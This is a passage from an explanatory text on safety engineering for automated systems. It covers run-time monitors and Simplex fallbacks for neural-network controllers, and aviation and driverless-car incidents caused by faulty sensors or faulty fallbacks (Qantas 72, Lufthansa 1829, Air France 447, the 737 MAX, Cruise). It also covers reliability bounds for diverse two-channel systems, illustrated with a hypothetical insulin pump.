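ASTM International adopted this approach for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance. The first version follows the Simplex architecture, and the second also allows filters. The standard is meant to let developers use complex functions that they cannot verify by traditional methods. One way to certify such an aircraft is to focus most of the verification work on the monitor, the decision logic and the fallback.

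The standard allows several fallbacks, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and keeping the drone out of a prohibited area, and these can conflict. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a prohibited area to avoid hitting the ground. The alternative, checking every possible manoeuvre against all the limits together, can find a better escape, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it greatly increases cost and development time.

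### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the advanced controller. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces in a tight turn.

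The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

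Its developers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

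In a 1995 study of when a recovery would feel necessary, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times, in *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, reports that 12 F-16s and three F-22s were saved. The figures probably come from different dates. They are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but a count of successes doesn't give a failure rate. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but this is a developer's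 claim, not an observed drop in deaths.

### A neural network with a trusted backup

In Auto GCAS, the advanced controller is a trained pilot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machine-learning components as well, because testing and verification cannot guarantee that these components will encounter only situations their developers anticipated.

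Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two such systems. In each, a neural network and the safety functions ran on the same chip but in separate software environments. Only the safety side could control the motors, so an attacker who took over the network's side could not bypass the monitor.

The first system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Nesti and colleagues calculated an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region from which the trusted controller can recover. The monitor switched to the trusted controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only once it fell to 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum and the network began to lose control of it, the trusted controller restored its balance.

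The monitor also switched if the network's response arrived late. In 10,000 measurements, the longest complete exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

However, the monitor checked the pendulum's present state instead of predicting its next one, so a sufficiently bad command could have taken the pendulum out of its recoverable region before the monitor reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but without the prediction they cannot claim the Simplex guarantee.

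The second system was a small rover that drove along a corridor of about 20 metres. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor first limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The design corrects commands first and takes over only if that is not enough. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. In another run, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, but the speed limits kept it under control and it finished the course.

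The rover's side limits were less conservative than its front limits, because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered this safe because the network could not command speeds above 1 metre per second. But the simulated attack removed that restriction, so part of the protection depended on the component it was meant to protect against. The rover survived the test, but a few successful runs are not enough to establish a failure rate.

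### A monitor that uses the network's output

In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the monitor use some of the learned component's output. They built on an earlier design for cars in which a simple program detects obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can prove that this program will detect any obstacle within known limits of distance and height. If the program detects an obstacle that the neural network misses, the monitor stops the car.

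The lidar program cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for harmless objects beside the road. The new design takes the lane boundaries from the neural network. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator without other traffic. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

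| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Original monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With either monitor, the car never completed its route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's position back to a planner and requested a new route before intervening. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, sometimes because the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

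Using lane information adds a risk when the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. The original monitor would still stop for the obstacle, but the new one may place it in the wrong lane and ignore it. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe command with probability f₁, a missed obstacle does so with probability f₂ if nothing stops it, and a lane error misleads the monitor with probability f₃. When both errors occur, the probabilities of an unsafe command are

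- f₁ with the original monitor,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new monitor,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no monitor.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. So in this situation the new monitor is better than no monitor, but much worse than the original.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety guarantee stays the same, because neither design promises safety when lane detection fails. A car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, much like one with broken brakes. They also prohibit the monitor from using anything the network's obstacle detection depends on.

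However, their definition of independence requires only that neither function use the other's output. In the test, the same neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or heavy rain could cause errors in both at once, just as difficult inputs make separately written programs fail together. The experiments assumed correct lane detection, so they measured the reduction in unnecessary stops without measuring this risk. A designer would have to record how often the two errors coincide in real driving before deciding whether the reduction is worth the risk.

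### When the fallback causes the problem

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started the fallback for that case, which was to pull over. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to crashes.

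Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car should have stayed where it was because a person was under it. The fallback needed its own operating envelope. Hobbs and colleagues describe a suitable component, an interlock monitor that prevents recovery manoeuvres when they would be dangerous. The monitor would have had to block any movement after a collision until someone had established that nobody was under or beside the car.

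Stopping can cause problems too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. They passed thousands of dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

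Waiting for confirmation is cautious for a single car, but the power cut made many cars wait at once, much as a common cause can disable several channels. In an invented example, ten staff members who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute, which is plenty on an ordinary day. If 200 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. A designer therefore has to test a fallback that relies on people with the largest number of simultaneous requests that a single event could cause.

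The insulin pump's fallback also relies on a person, because the wearer has to take over before the two-hour limit on stopping runs out. If the wearer may need 40 minutes to wake up and prepare an injection, and the insulin takes another 20 minutes to work, the alarm has to sound within an hour of the pump stopping.

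## When the measured state is wrong

An operating envelope can only use the measured state. Suppose the pump's sensor reads 180 while the wearer's true blood sugar is 100. The formula subtracts 20 for sensor error and 80 for the floor, divides the remaining 80 by 40 and permits two units in total. One unit is still active, so the pump delivers one more. The two units together lower the true level by 80, from 100 to 20. The pump followed its rule, but the rule allowed for a sensor error of 20 and the actual error was 80.

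In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) distinguishes a broken sensor circuit, which the electronics detect and report, from a bent or miscalibrated sensor, whose wrong readings are still labeled "valid". Four well-documented aviation cases began with wrong readings that looked valid. Three of them involved the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so automatic functions push the nose down when the measured angle is high.

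### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), reported that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

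Three units supplied the angle of attack, and one had begun to send brief false values. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2 rather than the middle of all three values. This was because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together, so a sideways slip could distort both readings and make the middle value wrong even when sensor 1 was correct. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with unit 3.

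One short spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when it ended. The computers would have rejected the unit if a false value had lasted more than a second, but both spikes were too short. The computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a correct 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees. Two protective functions reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

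The command and monitor sides of each computer read the sensors at slightly different moments, so their results differed and control passed from one computer to another. But every computer followed the same specification, and less than three minutes later a different one commanded a second, milder dive.

The ATSB knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. It concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing every kind of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at transitions between modes. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any single unit cannot affect it, according to a separate ATSB notice (2011).

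### Lufthansa Flight 1829

A fix for one faulty unit does not help when two fail in the same way. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, according to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). The two sensors stuck at similar, believable values, so the computers received a constant angle of about 4.5 degrees.

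The angle at which the protection acts decreases as the aircraft flies faster. By the time that angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, it was below the frozen reading. The co-pilot switched off the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower.

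The computers used sensors 1 and 2 unless they had rejected one of them. About a minute after the dive began, they rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, because its reading differed too much from the average of all three.

The crew found no suitable checklist, so they exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. A fault message named sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary, but this changed nothing. For most of an hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. The crew then switched off unit 2, which left the computers with too few accepted units to run the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

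Sensors of the same type in the same cold air are not independent. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier flight near Perpignan on which two angle-of-attack sensors also froze together, because rinsing the aircraft three days before had let water into both. The ATSB reports that when Airbus developed the A330 and A340, it considered whether two units might fail alike and judged it extremely improbable.

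### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. These probes measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explains in its *Final Report* (2012) that the measured speeds became temporarily inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections.

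The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system reacted as designed when it rejected the speed data. Unlike the computers on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights, it did not act on a false state. However, rejecting the data left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting.

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their control inputs took the aircraft out of its flight envelope in less than a minute. All 228 people on board died.

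In Simplex architecture terms, the co-pilots were the trusted controller, but nobody had established that they could recover from this state. Switching off a protection that lacks good data can be the right decision, but it is safe only if whoever takes over can do the job without that protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

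The original version of MCAS used a single angle-of-attack sensor. If its reading was falsely high, MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could move it back with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it acted again. If the pilots undid 1.5 degrees after each 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees from where it started after four commands. Eventually, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

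Each command was limited, but the total was not. The pump has the same flaw if its formula leaves out active insulin.

A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could deal with the problem. After the first crash, it ordered a revised procedure for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash followed four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

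| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Uses one | Compares two, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | Can act again five seconds after the pilot releases the switch | Acts once, and cannot act again until the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Size | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees per event, with a separate limit on the total |
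| Flight control computers | No cross-check of stabilizer commands | Each computer checks the other's commands |

The redesign uses both redundancy and an operating envelope. MCAS stops if its two sensors disagree, and the limits on the repetition and size of its commands apply whatever the sensors read. If both sensors read too high by the same amount, comparing them does not reveal the error, but MCAS can still make only one limited command. The limit on the total size of its commands leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to keep the aircraft level with the control column alone.

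The limits also matter when only one sensor is left. If the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, MCAS continues with the other sensor and has no second reading to check it against. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, but the limits would still apply if one happened.

Two readings that differ by up to 5.5 degrees pass the comparison, so the software handles small errors separately. It takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result, which reduces the effect of a reading that swings up and down. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, the result stays at 3. The cross-check between the computers can reveal a faulty computer but not a false reading, because both computers use the same sensor data for it.

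Stopping MCAS when its sensors disagree works because the system can safely be off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that pilots do not need it to fly the aircraft. However, Boeing could not remove it from the design without a replacement, because the control column would feel too light to meet the regulations.

### Different sensors and plausibility checks

If several sensors of one type can fail together, the designer can add a sensor that works differently. An aircraft can compare the airspeed from its pitot probes with an estimate based on satellite navigation and a wind forecast. The estimate is less accurate, but ice in the probes does not affect it.

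For the pump, we assumed that the sensor reads dangerously high in 1 of 10,000 decisions. A designer could add a second sensor of the same type and have the pump withhold insulin when the two disagree. If the sensors share 10% of their failures, both read dangerously high in about 1 of 100,000 decisions, or once every 10,000 hours. If they use different measuring methods and share only 1% of their failures, this happens about once every 100,000 hours, which would still use up the whole failure rate allowed for SIL 1 before counting any other faults.

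Using different types of sensor adds expense and maintenance, and they disagree more often than identical sensors even when both are working properly. If one responds ten minutes later than the other and blood sugar is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, their readings differ by 20 mg/dL. The designer has to tolerate that difference, so the comparison will also miss real errors of that size.

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible or likely. If blood sugar never changes by more than 3 per minute, a reading that jumps from 100 to 180 within six minutes must be wrong. But a sensor that drifts upwards by 2 per minute passes the check every time, and after 40 minutes it reads 80 too high. A model of the body could detect the drift by predicting how far the insulin should have lowered the reading. However, a meal can also keep the reading high, so the model also needs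 data on what the wearer has eaten.

The ATSB lists three checks that might have prevented the Qantas dives or made them less severe: limits on each input's rate of change, limits on its range, and a comparison of the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It also warns that each added check takes computing time, adds complexity and can introduce new errors.

The BFU's figures for the Lufthansa flight show how a comparison with pitch could work. During the dive, the nose pointed 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet per minute. If it was flying at about 220 metres per second, its path sloped down at about 5.3 degrees. Assuming no vertical wind, the angle of attack was therefore about 5.3 − 3.5 = 1.8 degrees, but the frozen sensors gave 4.5 degrees.

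The difference is only 2.7 degrees, so the 5.5-degree tolerance used on the 737 MAX would have missed it. A much tighter tolerance might reject healthy sensors in gusts and turns. The corresponding check for a neural network that interprets camera images is a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### Limiting the protection's authority

Some wrong readings will pass every check, so the designer should also limit the harm the protection can do when it acts on one. If the pump's sensor sticks at 180, the formula permits a new dose whenever earlier insulin wears off, because the reading never falls. The original MCAS kept moving the stabilizer for the same reason. A cap of three units in any four hours would stop the doses from adding up, whatever the sensor reads.

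The cap would not have prevented the fall to 20 at the start of this section, because that took only two units. It can also make the pump deliver too little insulin when the sensor is right. At a true level of 300, with no insulin active, the formula permits (300 − 20 − 80)/40 = 5 units, which would lower the level to 100. With the cap, the pump delivers three, and the level falls only to 180. A good basis for the cap is how much insulin the wearer can counteract by eating sugar, just as the limit on MCAS depends on what pilots can counteract with the control column.

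An automated function's authority can also depend on the state. On the A330, one of the two functions behind the Qantas dives was not available at the low speeds flown near the ground. Below 500 feet, the other acted only if the high angle-of-attack reading lasted two seconds, and the computers would have rejected a faulty unit before then. Partly for this reason, the ATSB judged that the flaw was very unlikely to cause the loss of an aircraft.

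A protection with too little authority will not work in a real emergency. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Airbus A321 whose crew did not notice it losing speed on approach to Paris. The protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. The designer therefore has to weigh the harm from a false intervention against the harm from a needed one that is too weak.

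### What to do when the state is unknown

The envelope also needs a rule for when the system detects that it cannot trust its readings. A railway interlocking assumes the most restrictive value, but the pump can do this only for a short time. If it assumes that blood sugar is low, it withholds insulin, and the two-hour limit begins.

A system can use the last good value to bridge a short gap. The pump can still use a reading from six minutes ago, but not one from an hour ago. The designer also has to specify how the system returns to normal. On the Qantas flight, the computers correctly ignored the first spike, but then accepted the next reading only because 1.2 seconds had passed.

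An insulin pump with two sensors could stop dosing and sound an alarm when their readings differ by more than 40. The wearer would then check their blood sugar with a finger-prick test and inject insulin by hand if necessary. Automatic dosing would resume only when three consecutive readings from both sensors agree with each other and with the test. Requiring three readings prevents a single chance match from restarting the pump, but they take at least 12 minutes from first to last. Every false alarm may also wake the wearer.

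### When operators lose track of the mode

Switching to a simpler mode can also confuse operators, because the same action may now have a different effect. Mode confusion means that an operator believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. Airbus aircraft have three main modes. Normal law has all the protections, alternate law keeps some, and direct law has none. Pulling the stick fully back does not stall the aircraft in normal law as long as the sensors are right, but it can in alternate law.

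After the second Qantas dive, the crew noticed that the aircraft no longer adjusted its stabilizer automatically. They concluded that it was in direct law, but the flight data showed alternate law. They were also hearing false stall and overspeed warnings, and fault messages kept scrolling past. The message that would have told them to switch off the faulty data unit did not appear in time.

A crew that knows which mode the aircraft is in also needs to know what to do. On Air France 447, one of the co-pilots called out the change to alternate law within seconds, but the crew still needed the right procedure for flying without reliable airspeed readings. The Lufthansa crew, by contrast, had to leave normal law deliberately to regain full control, and no checklist included that step.

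A clear procedure can help a crew switch off a faulty unit much sooner. In 2006, the unit that later failed on Qantas 72 produced similar spikes on the same aircraft, and the crew took 30 minutes to switch it off. After the Qantas 72 accident in 2008, Airbus issued a procedure for this fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem that December, the crew switched off the unit after 28 seconds, according to the ATSB, and no dive followed. These are single flights, but the December crew acted well within the two minutes that passed between the start of the fault and the dive on Qantas 72.

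The pump should likewise show its wearer what has changed, what to do, and by when. "Automatic dosing off. Test now. Inject by 3:40 if needed" is more useful than "Mode 3". The pump should also warn the wearer before it leaves exercise mode. If the mode expires after an hour while the wearer is still running, the pump calculates doses as if each unit lowered blood sugar by 40, when each unit actually lowers it by 80.

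## Choosing between the two methods, or combining them

Redundancy did not save Ariane 5 because both redundant units ran the same program. On Lufthansa Flight 1829, envelope protection pushed the nose down because two sensors had frozen. Each method may cover weaknesses in the other, so a designer has to decide which to rely on and whether to add the other.

### Five questions

1. *Is there a safe state that the system can reach in time and stay in for long enough?* If so, a pair of channels that stops on disagreement may be enough, or an interlock that blocks the action. If not, the system needs channels that carry on after a failure, or an envelope whose fallback can do the essential part of the job.
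2. *Can the designer state safe behaviour more simply than good behaviour?* A railway interlocking's rule is far simpler than a timetable, so an envelope works well. An aircraft's navigation unit is different, because the only way to check a calculated position is to determine it again by other means. That calls for redundant channels.
3. *Are the expected errors random or systematic?* Identical channels protect against random hardware failures but not against mistakes in the program. Diverse channels help with mistakes they do not share. An envelope can block a harmful command whatever caused it, if the rule covers the hazard.
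4. *Can several answers be right?* If so, a voter that compares outputs may reject good answers. An envelope only has to establish that the chosen answer is permitted.
5. *What does a spurious trip cost?* If it costs little, any one channel can stop the system, and the margins can be wide. If it is expensive or dangerous, the designer can require two channels to agree before the system stops, or correct commands first and stop only if that fails.

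For the pump, the answers favour an envelope. Skipping a dose does no harm, and the pump can safely stop for two hours, though a long stop is harmful. A short formula is enough to check whether a dose is safe, while finding the best dose requires predicting meals and exercise. The most worrying errors are systematic, and two slightly different doses can both be right.

When the answers conflict, a system usually needs both methods. For example, an airliner's flight controls need redundancy because they have no safe state in the air, and they need an envelope because a mistake in the control laws would affect every computer.

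| | Identical channels | Diverse channels | Envelope with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Random failures in one channel | Random failures, and design errors in one channel | Any command outside the permitted set |
| Faults missed | Design errors and false shared inputs | Shared misunderstandings, hard cases and false shared inputs | Hazards the rule leaves out, false state measurements, and missing actions unless the fallback acts |
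| Loss of service | Low with three channels, higher with a pair that stops | Higher, because healthy channels disagree more often | Each intervention, including needless ones |
| Cost | Extra hardware and a voter | Several development teams, and every change made several times | Hazard analysis, good sensors and a trusted fallback |
| Evidence needed | Failure rates and a search for common causes | Shared failures counted on representative inputs | A justified list of hazards, verified rules and fallback, and known sensor errors |

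Redundancy also makes a system harder to secure, because every added channel gives an attacker another target. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends that developers of automated vehicles weigh the benefits of diversity against this larger attack surface and the added complexity.

### A complex channel and a simple one

In the early 1990s, Bev Littlewood helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood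 and Rushby (2012) showed how to combine a claim about how often one channel fails with a claim that the other may be free of faults.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so

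P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

This is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

A fault somewhere in B has no influence on whether A fails on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore p_A, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

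With two fallible channels, the corresponding product is P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails). The second factor is usually larger than B's ordinary failure rate, because a demand that causes A to fail is probably a hard one. Imperfection, by contrast, is a property of the whole program and does not vary between demands.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains a version of this argument with two urns. One contains every demand the system could face, and the other contains every program that the developers of B could have produced. A draw from the first urn determines whether A fails, and a separate draw from the second determines whether B has the desired quality. If both channels are fallible, however, the same demand determines whether each fails.

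In the pump, A is the machine-learning component and B is the program that checks each dose against the envelope. An overdose happens only if A commands a dangerous dose and B lets it through. A commands a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 decisions. If B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability of an overdose is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per decision. Three similar channels that share 10% of their failures gave about 10⁻⁴.

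The bound of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities, so no one should expect to observe it as a rate. If every pump runs the same check, there is a 99% chance that the check blocks all the dangerous doses and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the bound assumes that every pump delivers an overdose about every 100 hours.

### Sensors and the specification

The product leaves out anything that defeats both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a common cause:

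P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving B further achieves little. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the example with p_B at 10⁻³, and the result falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

For the pump, the main common cause of failure is the sensor, which we assumed reads dangerously high in 1 of 10,000 decisions. When it does, the component requests too much insulin and the check permits it. The table shows the effect of these errors. In the last row, the pump has two sensors that use different measuring methods and share 1% of their failures, and it withholds insulin when they disagree.

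| Design | Overdoses per decision | Average time between overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar channels, perfect sensor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 weeks |
| Component and check, perfect sensor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 months |
| Three similar channels, one shared sensor | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 weeks |
| Component and check, one shared sensor | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 weeks |
| Component and check, two different sensors | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 months |

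With one shared sensor, the envelope is only about twice as good as the three channels. Adding the second type of sensor restores most of the envelope's advantage.

A wrong specification can also cause both channels to fail. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect only if it never violates the safety properties the system actually needs, regardless of its written requirements. A mathematical proof that the pump's check follows its formula therefore doesn't show that the check is perfect. If the specifications for the component and the check both leave out exercise, the designer has to count that error in C.

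British nuclear assessors do not accept a claim below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure. With that limit, even two excellent channels cannot support a claim close to aviation's 10⁻⁹. p_B is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly verified software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing this probability.

### Doubts about the estimates

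A designer who puts p_A at 10⁻³ will not be certain of that number. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, showed that the designer can multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. Suppose the pump's designer is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the designer can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁵, even if both claims might be wrong for the same reason.

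An assessor's remaining doubt can dominate the average probability of system failure. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that the corresponding value for B is below 10⁻². In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the average probability of system failure is about 5%, because the remaining 5% allows for a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the two values are no higher than 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ruling out very bad values can therefore be more useful than arguing for a slightly better estimate.

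Testing cannot easily show that B is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion demands passes the same tests. Zhao and colleagues found that if an assessor has only limited prior beliefs about B, even an unlimited number of successful tests might not make the assessor more confident that B is perfect. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a probability of failure no higher than some tiny value ε. For a reactor that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that B never fails.

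If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails with probability of at most ε, because it cannot fail unless B does. If B is not, the earlier argument applies. With p_B now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, this gives

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

Successful tests can now reduce p_B, but they help much more if the development process was good. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor believes before testing that at least 90% of programs developed in this way are perfect. The upper limit on p_B then falls from 10% to 4.7% after 1,000 successful tests and to 2.5% after 100,000. If the assessor believes only that at least 22% are perfect, roughly the share of the Knight–Leveson programs that never failed, the limit is still 74% after 100,000 successful tests.

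Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels is still not valid. For such channels, Littlewood and Povyakalo start from the assessor's confidence that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*.

### Monitors that intervene wrongly

A run-time monitor can cause harm when the controller is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to cover this:

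risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A × p₁) + c₂(M₂ + F_B × p₂).

The first half covers failures that the monitor misses, where c₁ is the harm from one such failure, F_A is how often the controller fails, and p₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures. The second half covers needless interventions, where c₂ is the harm from each one, p₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them, and F_B is how often a monitor with such a fault would intervene needlessly. M₁ and M₂ cover errors from parts that the monitor shares with the controller, such as sensors.

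A fault that makes the monitor miss failures matters only when the controller fails, which should be rare, whereas a fault that triggers needless interventions can do harm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that a p₁ of 10⁻³ would be useful, but that p₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm is dangerous. If extensive tests show that needless interventions are rare, p₂ can be higher.

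Suppose an overdose is 10,000 times as harmful as a skipped dose (the weights in this example are invented). With p₁ at 10⁻² and perfect sensors, the pump delivers 10⁻⁴ overdoses per hour, so the first half of the formula is 1. If p₂ is also 10⁻² and a faulty monitor intervenes needlessly every ten hours, the rate of needless interventions is 10⁻³ per hour. If each intervention only skips a dose, the second half is 0.001. If each one stops the pump until the wearer responds, which might be 1,000 times as harmful as a skipped dose, the second half is also 1. The monitor should therefore block single doses and stop the pump only when the problem persists.

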